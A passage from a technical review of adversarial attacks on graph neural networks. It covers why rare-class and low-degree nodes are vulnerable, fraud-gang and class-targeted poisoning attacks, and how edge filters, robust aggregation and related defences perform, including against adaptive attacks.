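For now, the argument that rare-class nodes are easier to attack rests on two claims. Rare-class nodes should have narrower margins, and Ngo and colleagues found that nodes with narrow margins are highly vulnerable. Only the second claim has been measured directly. Low recall means that many rare-class nodes are on the wrong side of the boundary, but the others may not be close to it. When a GCN gets only a quarter of Cora's rare-class papers right, those may be the papers with the cleanest neighbourhoods and the widest margins. In the two-class example, the rare-class nodes that were classified correctly were still much easier to flip, but that depended on the noise being normally distributed and the neighbours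 all being of the right class.

When there are more than two classes, a skewed prior protects a common-class node from being labelled as rare, but not from being labelled as another common class. An attacker who doesn't care which wrong label results may therefore find common-class nodes almost as easy to flip as rare-class ones.

### Why overall accuracy hides the problem

Studies of attacked graphs often report a single accuracy for the whole test set, as *Spectrally unstable nodes drive reliability failures in graph learning* (2024) does for node classification. Suppose a test set has 1,000 common nodes and 100 rare ones, and a model classifies 950 and 60 of them correctly. If an attack reduces the 60 to 20 without changing the 950, overall accuracy falls from 91.8% to 88.2%. The attack looks mild, but the model now misclassifies two-thirds of the rare nodes it had classified correctly.

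The same arithmetic means that a model can lower its total error by shifting the boundary so that it misclassifies more of the rare class. In the earlier example at n = 2, moving the boundary from zero to 0.58 cuts the total error rate from 7.9% to 3.7% but raises the rare class's error rate from 7.9% to 27%.

Balanced accuracy is better because every class counts equally, but it is still an average. On a graph with seven classes, a 40-point fall in one class's recall lowers balanced accuracy by less than six points.

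The most useful measure would be the misclassification rate for each class at each degree and attack budget. Studies should also report recall before and after the attack, since a class can have a low misclassification rate simply because it had almost no correctly classified nodes to flip.

Precision, the share of nodes labelled as rare that really are, also matters. Before any attack, the model labels 110 nodes as rare, 60 of them correctly. If an attack pushed another 50 common nodes into the rare class, common-class recall would fall by only five points, from 95% to 90%, but the model would now label 160 nodes as rare, with still only 60 correct.

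Experimenters would also need to choose targets by class. A random sample of 50 targets from this test set would include four or five rare nodes, so a single flip would change the rare class's rate by at least 20 points. Sampling equal numbers from each class and degree group would fix this.

A more controlled test would attack the same nodes in two models, one trained with many labels for their class and one with few, using the same attack budget. The nodes' degree and neighbourhood would be identical in both, so any difference in the misclassification rate would come from the labels. Guo and colleagues' procedure already produces both kinds of model, and Nettack or a similar targeted attack could be run on each. Measuring the effect of mixed neighbourhoods would also require comparing rare-class nodes of equal degree that have different shares of neighbours from their own class.

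## Attacks aimed at a whole class, with fraud detection as the example

In fraud detection, the attacker belongs to the rare class. A spammer wants a fake review to pass as genuine, so the attack only has to push it into the common class, which the boundary shift described in the previous section already favours. Because there are only two classes, a benign account can only flip to fraud, which the class prior makes less likely.

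The correct label is also less open to dispute. A fraudster who gains ten links to honest accounts is still a fraudster, so a detector that stops flagging the account has made an error. Fraudsters already copy ordinary behaviour and connect to ordinary accounts, so even the "clean" graph in these studies contains some evasion before a researcher attacks it.

Very small changes can be enough to make a GNN miss fraud. *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* found a fraudulent node in an Amazon graph that a GNN labelled non-fraudulent after one edge was added, or after the length of a username changed. This is a single example, so it doesn't show how often such changes work.

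### Fraud gangs

*Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks* (Choi, Kim and Whang, 2025) tested attacks on detectors built specifically for fraud. The paper's own attack, MonTi, tries to get a whole gang of fraudulent nodes classified as benign at once. It is a black-box evasion attack, in which the attacker cannot see inside the detector and so plans the attack using a stand-in model. Like *Cluster Attack*, MonTi adds fake nodes and leaves existing ones alone.

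The tests used three graphs, each with its own definition of a gang:

- GossipCop-S links news articles that several of the same users tweeted. A gang is a set of fake articles tweeted by one user.
- YelpChi links reviews. A gang is a set of fake reviews by one user, or of one product in the same month.
- LifeIns links medical insurance claims from an anonymous company, whose experts helped to group the fraudulent ones.

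MonTi uses a transformer, the kind of neural network used in language models, to process the gang, its surroundings and the fake nodes together. It generates the fake nodes' features and edges in one step, whereas most earlier methods add fake nodes one at a time and give each the same number of edges.

Three of the detectors were general models (GCN, GraphSAGE and GAT) and three were models designed for fraud detection. Of the specialised models, CARE-GNN and PC-GNN filter out dissimilar neighbours, while GAGA aggregates neighbours in groups based on their known labels. The table shows the share of gang members that each specialised model missed before and after an attack that used a GCN as the stand-in.

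| Graph | Fraud share | CARE-GNN | PC-GNN | GAGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GossipCop-S | 23.6% | 48.0% → 88.4% | 55.6% → 89.4% | 21.7% → 41.3% |
| YelpChi | 14.5% | 29.8% → 55.6% | 59.1% → 94.2% | 28.0% → 29.6% |
| LifeIns | 1.0% | 16.4% → 18.6% | 16.2% → 19.8% | 15.7% → 27.3% |

These figures include fraud that the detector missed even before the attack, so they are not misclassification rates in the sense used so far. On GossipCop-S, the attack made CARE-GNN misclassify at least 78% of the fake articles it had originally caught. The same calculation for LifeIns gives only about 3%.

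The low figures are weak evidence of robustness. A stand-in of the same type as the detector should help the attacker, but on YelpChi it made the attack on CARE-GNN much weaker, with 31.9% missed instead of 55.6%. PC-GNN showed the same pattern. Perhaps MonTi has trouble optimising through these models' neighbour selection, in which case a better attack might do more damage. The fraud in LifeIns is not inherently easy to detect under attack either, since the missed share rose from 27.7% to 99.5% when a GCN was both stand-in and detector.

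The attack sometimes worked without carefully designed features for the fake nodes. When Choi and colleagues gave them features copied from random existing articles, CARE-GNN still missed 78% of the gang members on GossipCop-S. GAGA missed only 26%, compared with 44% under the full attack in the same test, so designed features mattered much more against GAGA.

### Poisoning one chosen class

*Node Injection for Class-specific Network Poisoning* (Sharma, Kukreja and colleagues, 2023) instead uses fake nodes for poisoning, to get one class's members labelled as another class. Its attack, NICKI, has two versions. The plain version designs the fake nodes only to cause errors. The hidden version first gives them features and edges typical of the class they are meant to blend into, by default the largest in the graph.

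The number of fake nodes was between 3% and 15% of the size of the target class. The table shows a GCN's accuracy on the target class when the number of fake nodes was 15% of the class size. PolBlogs is a network of political blogs, and the Reddit graph here consists of posts in 41 classes.

| Graph | Clean | Plain attack | Hidden attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 81.9% | 39.8% | 72.1% |
| Citeseer | 74.0% | 45.3% | 73.2% |
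| PolBlogs | 93.2% | 65.2% | 85.3% |
| Reddit posts | 93.5% | 78.0% | 86.3% |

The plain attack looks far stronger, but it relies on someone labelling conspicuous fake nodes as members of the largest class. The hidden version makes that mistake more plausible but is much less effective. On Citeseer, it did no better at this budget than fake nodes with random edges and averaged features.

However, the hidden attack did more damage than the plain one against a defence that deletes edges between dissimilar nodes. With fake nodes equal to 10% of the target class on Cora, accuracy under one such defence fell to 40.4% after the plain attack and to 8.6% after the hidden one.

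The labelling assumption is easier to accept for fraud than for citations, because an operator may treat any account that nobody has reported as legitimate. In *Feature-Context Consistency*, Bayram and Cordy (2026) train a detector on a pool of accounts presumed legitimate in this way. When fraud made up 10% of that pool, the detector's success against fraudsters who link to well-connected honest accounts fell from 80.5% to 39.0% on a graph of Ethereum wallets, but it didn't fall on a graph of Reddit users.

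Whether small classes suffer more from this kind of poisoning remains unknown. Sharma and colleagues chose target classes with at least 100 test nodes and did not compare classes by size. Their budget also scales with the size of the target class, so a class of 1,000 nodes faces ten times as many fake nodes as a class of 100, which would hide part of any such effect. The choice of classes does matter: with a 7% budget on Cora, one target class fell from 81.8% to 50.7%, while another fell only from 82.1% to 80.5%. But they changed the class that the fake nodes imitated along with the target, so either change could explain the difference.

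Class imbalance may still help an attacker even if it has not moved the decision boundary, because a few fake nodes are harder to notice in a large class than in a small one.

### Rarity, sparse connections, camouflage or coordination

Attacks on fraudulent nodes may succeed often because the class is rare, its members have few connections, they disguise themselves, or they work together, but the cause could also be none of these. Choi and colleagues used MonTi against single papers in PubMed, a citation graph with no fraud or gangs, and allowed it one fake node with one edge. A GCN's misclassification rate rose from 24.3% to 85.3%.

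MonTi's results are poor evidence that rarity makes a class more vulnerable. CARE-GNN and PC-GNN lost the least performance under attack on LifeIns, where fraud is rarest, but the GCN lost the most there. The three graphs also differ in density, features and attack budget. The detectors were also trained with a loss that gives extra weight to the rare class, which counteracts the boundary shift. On YelpChi, CARE-GNN mislabelled 22.9% of the nodes outside the target gangs. Most of the nodes outside the gangs are presumably benign, so its boundary does not seem to favour the benign class much.

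The closest thing to a comparison by rarity comes from research on money laundering. In *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis*, Heijmans, Bilgi and colleagues (2026) attacked models that classify transactions, represented as edges, in two synthetic banking datasets. Illicit transactions make up 0.102% of one dataset and 0.051% of the other. The attacker knows the model and can redirect only illicit transactions, and only to accounts already involved in laundering.

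Redirecting half of them lowered one model's detection score by about 3% on the first dataset and 24% on the second. Random redirection lowered it by 2% and 4%. This is consistent with a rarity effect, but the datasets also differ in their accounts and transaction patterns, and two datasets are too few to tell whether rarity or these other differences explain the result.

**Sparse connections.** None of these studies sorts its results by the degree of the target. The nearest breakdown groups the gangs in GossipCop-S by how many nodes the gang and its direct neighbours contain:

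| Gang plus neighbours | CARE-GNN missed | GAGA missed |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 | 48.0% → 58.7% | 16.4% → 28.0% |
| 11 to 1,000 | 51.3% → 83.4% | 11.6% → 28.0% |
| Over 1,000 | 55.0% → 98.7% | 28.7% → 56.1% |

Choi and colleagues conclude that large gangs are the greater threat. That may be true in practice, because large gangs have more resources. But the table does not show that their members are individually easier to flip, since the attack budget rises with the size of the neighbourhood. By the paper's formula, a gang in the first row gets one fake node with at most nine edges, while a gang with 1,000 nodes in its neighbourhood gets 50 fake nodes with up to 47 edges each. The result is compatible with the earlier finding that low-degree nodes are easier to flip at a fixed budget.

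The evidence isolates **camouflage** better than any other cause. Bayram and Cordy injected fraudulent nodes into the same graph using different tactics and ran the same trained detectors on each, so the rarity of the class cannot explain the differences in detection between tactics. In their XBlock graph of Ethereum wallets, 0.7% of wallets are used for phishing, and in their Reddit graph, 3.3% of users are banned. The table shows how many injected nodes a GAT caught at a threshold meant to flag 5% of legitimate nodes.

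| Features | Surroundings | XBlock | Reddit users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | Random | 75.2% | 38.3% |
| Legitimate | Random | 10.2% | 18.2% |
| Fraudulent | Links to the ten best-connected legitimate nodes | 97.8% | 5.2% |

Copying features from legitimate nodes hid most of the nodes on XBlock. Linking nodes to hubs hid them on Reddit but made them easier to detect on XBlock.

The feature test is an extreme case. A phishing wallet must behave differently from a legitimate one in some way, so real fraudsters can copy only some features.

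Another test swapped features and surroundings independently, using Bayram and Cordy's own detector, which looks for nodes that do not fit their neighbours. The detector's score is the share of attackers caught multiplied by the share of legitimate nodes left alone as the data changes over time. On XBlock, it scored 0.94 for legitimate features in random surroundings but only 0.11 for fraudulent features in legitimate surroundings. On Reddit, it scored 0.63 for the latter combination. A fraudster with genuine connections could therefore evade this detector on XBlock almost regardless of features, but not on Reddit.

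MonTi attacks gangs, but Choi and colleagues did not compare them with equally large groups of unrelated fraudulent nodes under the same budget, so it is unclear how much of the attack's success depends on the connections between gang members.

Crude coordination can make fraud easier to detect. When Bayram and Cordy surrounded each fraudulent Reddit node with 50 interconnected decoys, the GAT caught 67% of the fraudulent nodes, compared with 38% of nodes in random surroundings.

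Real fraud rings may be more convincing. In YelpChi, fraudulent reviews resembled their neighbours slightly more than legitimate reviews did, and Bayram and Cordy's detector caught only 15% of the nodes with decoys. They attribute the resemblance to coordinated reviewing. That is plausible, but reviews of the same product in the same month may be alike for other reasons.

### Missed fraud and false alarms

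A detector that flags every account misses no fraud, so a low miss rate means little unless the number of false alarms is also reported. The two errors also harm different people, since missed fraud costs its victims money and a false alarm may block an honest customer.

Overall accuracy can also hide a successful attack on a fraud detector. On GossipCop-S, MonTi made CARE-GNN miss far more of the target gang, while the detector's error rate on nodes outside the gang stayed at about 18.7%.

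False alarms matter more as fraud gets rarer. Bayram and Cordy tested detectors after simulated changes in legitimate behaviour, with alarm thresholds fixed beforehand. On XBlock, a supervised detector called XGBGraph caught 98% of injected attackers, and Bayram and Cordy's own detector caught 99%. Their miss rates were almost identical, but XGBGraph flagged 17.8% of legitimate wallets, compared with 5.2% for the other detector. Applied to the graph's 1,127 phishing wallets and roughly 152,000 others, those rates would mean about 25 false alarms for every phishing wallet that XGBGraph caught and about seven for the other detector.

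Heijmans and colleagues recommend monitoring both errors, with and without an attack. They report their results in PR-AUC, which summarises the trade-off between precision and recall over all thresholds in one score. It suits rare classes better than accuracy because many correctly ignored transactions cannot inflate it. But a bank cannot tell from a 24% fall in PR-AUC whether it would miss more laundering or block more legitimate payments, since that depends on where it sets its threshold.

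## Checking edges for consistency and averaging robustly

CARE-GNN and PC-GNN, two of the fraud detectors in the previous section, ignore neighbours that look unlike the node they are classifying. General defences against false edges similarly remove or reduce the weight of edges that seem inconsistent with the rest of the data. A second family of defences keeps every edge but replaces the mean with an average that a few extreme inputs cannot move far.

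Both families of defence discard or discount inputs. That suits a node with fifty neighbours, most of them genuine. But if a node has only one neighbour and the defence wrongly discards that edge, only the node's own features remain.

### Removing edges between dissimilar nodes

The simplest check compares the features at the two ends of an edge. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data*, noticed that attacks mostly link a target to nodes with different features and labels. Their defence, which later papers call GCN-Jaccard, computes the Jaccard similarity of each pair of linked nodes before training:

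$$J = \frac{\text{words in both papers}}{\text{words in either paper}}$$

If one paper contains 20 vocabulary words, another contains 15, and they share five, then J is 5/30, or about 0.17. The defence deletes edges with low similarity. In the main experiments it deleted only edges between papers with no vocabulary words in common (J = 0).

The filter barely changed a GCN's accuracy on clean graphs, which went from 80.9% to 80.7% on Cora-ML and from 69.5% to 69.6% on Citeseer. But after Nettack, the GCN classified 24 of 40 Cora-ML targets correctly with the filter and only one without it. Three other attacks gave similar results.

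In one of their examples, Nettack attacked a paper with three edges by adding links to two papers that shared no words with it and deleting its link to a similar paper. GCN-Jaccard would remove both false edges, but because it only filters edges, it cannot restore the deleted one. A degree-1 node could lose its only edge this way.

### Reducing an edge's weight

GNNGuard applies a similar check inside the model, before every layer. It uses cosine similarity, which it computes from the features in the first layer and from the learned representations after that. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* describes the steps in the developers' code:

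1. Remove every edge whose ends have a similarity below 0.1.
2. Divide the remaining similarities by their sum, so that each node's neighbours have a total weight of 1.
3. Give the node itself a weight of 1/(1 + number of remaining neighbours), then replace every weight by its exponential.
4. Blend the result with the previous layer's weights.

Suppose a node has a true neighbour with similarity 0.3 and a false one with similarity 0.15. After step 2 their weights are 0.67 and 0.33, and the node's own weight is 0.33. The exponentials are 1.95, 1.40 and 1.40, so the false neighbour supplies 29% of the total, compared with 33% in a plain mean. If the node and its true neighbour both score 0.4 and the false neighbour scores −1, the result is −0.01 instead of −0.07, and the prediction still flips. (This leaves out the blending and a final adjustment for degree.)

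In this example, the gradual weighting barely helps, and only the cut-off at 0.1 could have protected the node. When a node has one neighbour, the weighting has no effect, because dividing a single similarity by itself always gives 1. A neighbour with similarity 0.11 gets the same weight as one with 0.9, and either supplies 62% of the total. An attacker who replaces a node's only edge therefore needs a false neighbour only similar enough to pass the cut-off.

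### What a filter costs a node with few edges

Every filter also removes some genuine edges. If it wrongly removes 10% of them, independently of one another, then the chance that a node of degree $d$ loses all its neighbours is $0.1^d$:

| Degree | Nodes left without neighbours |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 1% |
| 3 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 0.001% |

In practice the mistakes are unlikely to be independent. A paper with a very short abstract has few words in common with other papers, so a filter that wrongly removes one of its edges will probably remove others. This would isolate more of the higher-degree nodes than the table shows.

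Isolation harms a node only if the model needs its neighbour to classify it correctly, as when the node scores −0.2 and its neighbour scores 1. Suppose the filter removes 10% of true edges and 80% of false ones. Without an attack, it makes the model misclassify 10% of such degree-1 nodes. If an attacker adds a false edge to a node scoring −1, the filter prevents 72% of the resulting errors, because it has to keep the true edge (90%) and remove the false one (80%). For these degree-1 nodes, the filter improves accuracy only if an attacker targets more than about 12% of them.

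Comparing a GCN's average accuracy with and without a filter could easily hide this drawback. A fairer test would report clean accuracy separately for nodes with one, two and three edges.

### Why common neighbours do not help at degree 1

A filter can also use connections instead of features, keeping an edge only if its two ends share a neighbour. The reasoning is that two papers in the same field often cite the same third paper, whereas an attacker's edge usually joins distant parts of the graph.

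This test cannot work for a degree-1 node. A common neighbour would have to be a second neighbour of the node, and the node has only one, so its edge fails the test whether it is genuine or false.

An attacker can make the filter remove a low-degree node's only genuine edge and keep false ones. Suppose a degree-1 target paper cites only paper B, and the attacker links it to papers X and Y, which already cite each other. The target and X now share Y as a neighbour, and the target and Y share X, so both false edges pass. The genuine edge to B fails unless B happens to be linked to X or Y.

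The test has more evidence to use at higher degrees, since a node with ten edges can share up to nine neighbours with each node it is linked to. If two false neighbours are linked, each could still help the other pass the test, but the true neighbours would have a good chance of passing too.

### Averages that resist outliers

Robust averaging avoids the need to decide which edges are false. Its usual measure is the breakdown point, the smallest share of inputs that someone must corrupt to move the result arbitrarily far. For $n$ inputs:

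- A mean has a breakdown point of $1/n$, since one sufficiently extreme input is enough.
- The median, the middle value in order, has a breakdown point of about one half. With three inputs, it survives one false input but not two.
- A 30% trimmed mean drops the highest 30% and the lowest 30% of inputs, rounded down, and averages the rest. With three inputs, 30% is 0.9, which rounds down to zero. It therefore trims nothing and is no more robust than a mean.

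A degree-1 node with one false edge added has the same three inputs as these examples: its own features and those of its true and false neighbours. A median protects the node, but a 30% trimmed mean does not.

The table extends the earlier averaging example, in which every true input scores 0.4 and every false one −1. It shows how many false edges are needed to flip the prediction. The last column is for a model that keeps the node's own features separate from the neighbours' mean and weights the two equally.

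| Degree | Mean | 30% trimmed mean | Median | Own features kept separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 10 | 5 | 8 | 11 | 14 |
| 50 | 21 | 37 | 51 | 67 |

A median at least doubles the number of false edges an attacker needs at every degree, but that adds only one edge at degree 1, compared with thirty at degree 50. Robust averages therefore help high-degree nodes most, although these nodes need it least. An attacker who can add five false edges defeats all four methods at degree 1, but only the plain mean at degree 10.

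Keeping the node's own features separate does best in this table, which supports the earlier proof by Zhu and colleagues that giving those features more weight reduces the damage. But this design still takes a mean of the neighbours, so one false neighbour that scores −9 instead of −1 flips the degree-10 node on its own, while the median does not change. The design also depends on the node's own features being informative.

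Evidence from real graphs modestly favours this design. Ngo and colleagues ran Nettack on homophilous graphs with budgets of one to five changes. On average, the attack flipped the model's predictions for 44.8% of targets with GraphSAGE, which has this design, and 48.5% with the next most resistant undefended model.

### When true neighbours disagree

The table makes the median look better than it is by assuming that all true inputs agree. When a degree-1 node gains one strongly negative false neighbour, the median of the three inputs is the lower of the two true scores. If the node scores 1.0 and its true neighbour −0.2, their average is 0.4 and the model is right. After the false edge is added, the median is −0.2 and the prediction becomes wrong, even though the median stays bounded, as its breakdown point guarantees.

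A single neighbour that disagrees with the rest matters less when a node has more neighbours. For example, if nine of a degree-10 node's eleven true inputs are positive, an attacker needs at least seven false neighbours to push the median below zero.

### Soft versions of the median

A plain median is awkward to use in a neural network. Node representations have many dimensions, sorting is slow when repeated at every layer, and training works best when small changes in the inputs change the output smoothly. Geisler, Zügner and Günnemann (2020), in *Reliable Graph Neural Networks via Robust Aggregation*, solved this with the Soft Medoid. A medoid is the input with the smallest total distance to all the others. The soft version takes a weighted average in which central inputs count more:

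$$\text{weight of } x_i \;\propto\; \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_j \lVert x_i - x_j\rVert\Big)$$

As the temperature $T$ approaches zero, all the weight goes to the most central input, and as $T$ grows, the result approaches a plain mean. The later Soft Median is similar but weights each input by its distance from the neighbourhood's median.

In the degree-1 example, with inputs of 0.4, 0.4 and −1 and $T = 1$, both methods give about 0.25, so the prediction does not change. A more extreme false neighbour does not help the attacker, because its weight falls faster than its distance grows. With these true inputs, no single false neighbour can bring the Soft Medoid below about 0.24. The mean has no such limit, which is probably why one false edge could flip the degree-12 node in Chen and colleagues' test.

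Geisler and colleagues proved that the Soft Medoid has a breakdown point of about one half at any finite temperature, but at very high temperatures the resulting error bound is too loose to be useful. At $T = 50$, the degree-1 node in the example flips, as it does with a mean.

The guarantee also changes when edges are weighted, as in a GCN, because the false neighbours must then have less total weight than the true inputs. An attacker can exploit this by choosing low-degree neighbours. Suppose a degree-3 node has true neighbours with eleven edges each, and the attacker adds three neighbours that had one edge each before the attack. Counting the node itself as an input, the false neighbours are only 43% of the inputs and would be a minority under equal weighting, but they have 58% of the weight.

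### What robust averaging can guarantee

Geisler and colleagues tested their method mainly with certificates, which guarantee that a certain number of edge changes cannot alter a prediction. They classified many randomly altered copies of the graph, took a majority vote, and calculated that number from the size of the majority. The guarantee applies to the vote, not to a single run of the model.

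The Soft Medoid on its own did little for low-degree nodes. Geisler and colleagues suggest that with so few inputs, it is hard to tell an outlier from a genuine neighbour, and a few false edges are enough to exceed the breakdown point. They therefore combined it with graph diffusion, which gives each node weighted links to nodes further away. On Cora-ML, each node could then draw on up to 64 others.

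| Model on Cora-ML | Clean accuracy | Added edges certified | Deleted edges certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 82.3% | 0.25 | 5.37 |
| GCN-Jaccard | 77.5% | 0.02 | 5.43 |
| Diffusion only | 83.5% | 0.25 | 5.25 |
| Diffusion and median | 80.1% | 0.41 | 5.71 |
| Diffusion and Soft Medoid, T = 1 | 82.3% | 0.66 | 5.70 |
| Diffusion and Soft Medoid, T = 0.2 | 77.0% | 0.89 | 6.31 |

The last two columns are averages over correctly classified nodes. Diffusion alone was certified robust to no more added edges than a GCN, so the gain came from combining it with a robust average. For low-degree nodes, the combination raised a summary score of certified robustness up to eightfold.

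That is one of the few defence results broken down by degree, and it is encouraging, but the starting point was very low. Even the most robust model in the table is certified against less than one added edge on average, and it loses five points of accuracy. Certificates can understate robustness, so the true figures may be higher, and GCN-Jaccard's 0.02 does not prove that it is weaker than an undefended GCN.

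Geisler and colleagues generally found that making the model more robust than a GCN to edge changes also made it less robust to feature changes, although they could adjust the method to improve its robustness to feature changes.

### How the defences compare in the 2026 benchmark

The benchmark by Ngo and colleagues runs the same seven attacks against every defence, which makes the defences easier to compare. On Cora, changing one edge after training flipped the predictions for an average of 26.7% of targets with an undefended GCN, 20.8% with GCN-Jaccard and 7.4% with GNNGuard.

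The next table shows averages over the three homophilous citation graphs and includes two defences with robust aggregation, ElasticGNN and RUNG. ElasticGNN makes linked nodes' representations similar but tolerates large differences along some edges. RUNG reduces or removes the influence of neighbours that differ a lot. RobustGCN represents each node as a range of values and gives less weight to uncertain nodes.

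| Defence | One change | Five changes |
|---|---|---|
| None (four models) | 27.8% | 52.2% |
| RobustGCN | 28.8% | 55.6% |
| GCN-Jaccard | 24.8% | 50.9% |
| ElasticGNN | 23.4% | 43.9% |
| RUNG (without PubMed) | 18.8% | 33.2% |
| GNNGuard | 5.5% | 17.6% |

GCN-Jaccard's advantage is far smaller here than in the original paper. This may be because Ngo and colleagues chose each model's settings by its accuracy on clean data. If those settings included the similarity threshold, this would favour a threshold that removes few edges, since removing edges helps only under attack.

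The gap between GCN-Jaccard and GNNGuard may also come from their thresholds. If two papers with 20 and 15 words share a single word, a filter that deletes only edges with J = 0 keeps the edge between them. Their cosine similarity is 1/√(20·15), or about 0.06, so GNNGuard's cut-off removes it. GNNGuard also checks edges again in later layers. A stricter filter removes more false edges, but probably more genuine ones too.

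The misclassification rate leaves out nodes that the defended model already gets wrong, so it does not capture this harm. If GNNGuard isolates a node that can't be classified correctly without its neighbours, the model misclassifies it and the node never becomes a target. The isolated nodes that do become targets can be classified from their features alone, so they are likely to withstand an attack on their edges.

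In the most extreme case, Chameleon, no attack flipped a single GNNGuard prediction at any budget, because the defence had removed every edge in the graph. Linked pages in Chameleon mostly belong to different classes, and a similarity check flags such links as suspicious. With no edges left, the model classifies each page by its own features alone. False edges therefore cannot affect it, but it also cannot use any information in the true edges.

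*Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* gives a better way to score a defended GNN under global attacks. It counts robustness only while the GNN is more accurate than a model that ignores edges, so a defence that removed every edge would score zero.

GNNGuard did not remove every edge on Squirrel, the other heterophilous graph, and one change after training flipped 31.4% of its targets there, compared with 38.9% for an undefended GCN. The benchmark reports the same GNNGuard figure for poisoning, so one of them may be a copying error. RUNG did much better on Squirrel. On both heterophilous graphs, one change after training flipped fewer than 2% of RUNG's targets, although poisoning raised this to between 12% and 14%.

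### Attacks that take the defence into account

An attacker who knows about a filter can choose edges that pass it. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* tested seven popular defences this way on Cora-ML and Citeseer, with attackers who knew the model, its weights and the data. The defences' robustness scores, measured across a range of attack budgets, were on average 40% lower than under attacks designed for an undefended GCN. Almost half of the defences did worse than an undefended GCN.

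The researchers first tuned each defence's settings to make it as robust as possible without losing clean accuracy, and they tuned the GCN in the same way. Unfair testing therefore does not explain this result.

The researchers broke GCN-Jaccard in about half an hour by restricting Nettack to edges that the filter would keep. The false edges it chose joined nodes of different classes about as often as those in attacks on a plain GCN, so sharing a few words is a poor sign of sharing a class. On a graph of Cora's size, even if only one in twenty papers from other fields passed the filter, the attacker would have about a hundred to choose from, and might need only one for a degree-1 target.

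Adaptive attacks on GNNGuard linked nodes with very similar features and deleted more edges than attacks on most other models did. Deleting edges is a natural response to a defence that filters them, and it is especially effective against a node with one true neighbour.

Low-degree targets are also the easiest to attack by brute force. The strongest attack on a single node was often to try every possible edge change at the target and its neighbours and keep the most damaging one. For a degree-1 node in Cora-ML, the first change takes about 5,000 trials. The attack needs no special adaptation because it queries the defended model itself.

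GRAND, which trains on randomly altered versions of the data, and the Soft Median combined with diffusion both stayed more robust than a GCN in some settings, though by less than their developers had reported. The Soft Median's advantage is consistent with its mathematical guarantee, which does not assume that false edges look unusual in any particular way. But attackers still evaded it, partly by choosing false neighbours similar enough not to look like outliers.

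The result for similarity filters also held on a larger graph, OGB-arXiv. A version of GCN-Jaccard for continuous features resisted an ordinary attack reasonably well, but did slightly worse than an undefended GCN under an adaptive attack.

### What the newer tests add

In their 2026 benchmark, Ngo and colleagues retested GCN-Jaccard, GNNGuard, GRAND and RobustGCN, mostly with attacks planned on a separate, undefended model. They left out attacks built to defeat a particular defence because they wanted to study attackers who do not know which defence they face. GNNGuard's 7.4% is therefore a fair estimate for such attackers, but weak evidence of how GNNGuard would perform against an attacker who knows it is in use.

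They did run an adaptive version of one attack, PR-BCD, against ElasticGNN and RobustGCN, but it performed much like the ordinary version and sometimes worse. With two changes on Cora, it flipped 49.3% of RobustGCN's targets, while the ordinary version flipped 58.0%. These results do not show that knowing the defence is useless, because an attacker who knows it can always fall back on the ordinary attack. The adaptive version probably did worse because it had not found the best changes.

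Their simple baseline, which often links targets to hubs, exposes another gap in the defences. It was the strongest attack on GRAND in 26 of 30 settings on homophilous graphs, ahead of methods that need far more computation, but it was always the weakest against GCN-Jaccard. So a defence can look strong or weak depending on which attacks a study includes, even when none of those attacks is adapted to it.

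Neither study shows how well a given defence protects low-degree nodes. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* chose 20 targets in each of six degree groups, ranging from nodes with one edge to nodes with 15 to 25, but reported results by degree only for all the models combined. Ngo and colleagues gave rates by degree only for undefended models. Both have the data to answer this, since their targets cover a wide range of degrees.

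### One threshold for every class

None of these tests separates rare classes from common ones, so a filter's effect on rare classes can only be inferred. A single threshold may remove more of the rare classes' genuine edges, because rare-class nodes tend to have more neighbours from other classes, and those neighbours are usually less similar to them.

In the earlier block-model example, a rare-class node had about 1.9 neighbours, and 30% of them shared its class. For a common-class node, the share was 98%. If a filter removes 5% of edges within a class and 40% of edges between classes, the rare-class node loses about 30% of its genuine edges, compared with about 6% for the common-class node.

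But losing more of its edges can help the rare-class node. It now has about 1.3 neighbours, 40% of them from its own class instead of 30%. If inputs from its own class score 1 and others score −1, the sum of its inputs rises from 0.24 to 0.74, which puts the node further from the decision boundary. One false edge that passes the filter would still flip its classification.

The main danger is that a filter will remove edges between nodes of the rare class. This could happen if members of the class have little in common, as is often the case with fraud. It could also happen in GNNGuard's later layers, which compare learned representations. Yan and colleagues found that training on skewed labels spreads out the representations of rare-class nodes, and this spread may make the nodes fail a similarity test more often.

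Tuning for overall accuracy can add to the problem, because it favours a stricter threshold that corrects six common-class nodes even if it introduces errors on five rare-class ones.

Attackers from a rare class can also get past a similarity filter by imitating the nodes they link to, as the fake nodes did in Sharma and colleagues' hidden attack.

Developers could easily check whether a filter treats classes unequally, without running an attack. They could apply the filter to a clean graph with known labels and count the edges it removes within and between classes, separately for each class and degree. They could also count the nodes in each group that the filter leaves with no neighbours.

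## Giving low-degree nodes more to rely on

Edge filters and robust averages work with the inputs a node already has, and a node with one edge has very few. Other defences give such a node extra inputs, such as new neighbours or a learned adjustment to its features. These inputs help only if they point to the right class, and most of these methods choose them using a graph or model that an attacker may already have changed.

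### Pruning first, then adding links

De2GNN, the defence that Fang and colleagues designed for low-degree nodes under attack, works in four steps:

1. It applies Jaccard pruning to the whole graph, with a threshold tuned for each dataset.
2. It trains a stand-in GNN on the pruned graph. If that model classifies a low-degree node with enough confidence, De2GNN links the node to the $p$ nodes that the model most confidently puts in the same class.
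3. It builds a second graph from features alone, in which each node has links to the $k$ nodes it most resembles. An attacker who changes only edges cannot affect this graph.
4. It runs a separate GCN on each graph and learns, node by node, how much weight to give each result.

Low degree again means five edges or fewer. The second step uses a confidence cut-off between 0.5 and 0.9, so the least certain nodes get no new links and benefit only from the similarity graph.

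As Fang and colleagues write the rule, every low-degree node assigned to a class is linked to the same $p$ nodes, which become hubs. Suppose that $p$ is 3 and that 200 low-degree nodes share the same three hubs. One of them is a target whose only original neighbour has no other original edges and also links to the hubs. In a linear two-layer GCN, about three-quarters of the weight in the target's final score then comes through the hubs from the other low-degree nodes assigned to the same class. The links therefore pull the target towards the average of whatever class the stand-in model chose for it. This makes the target harder to flip if the model chose correctly, but reinforces the error if it chose wrongly.

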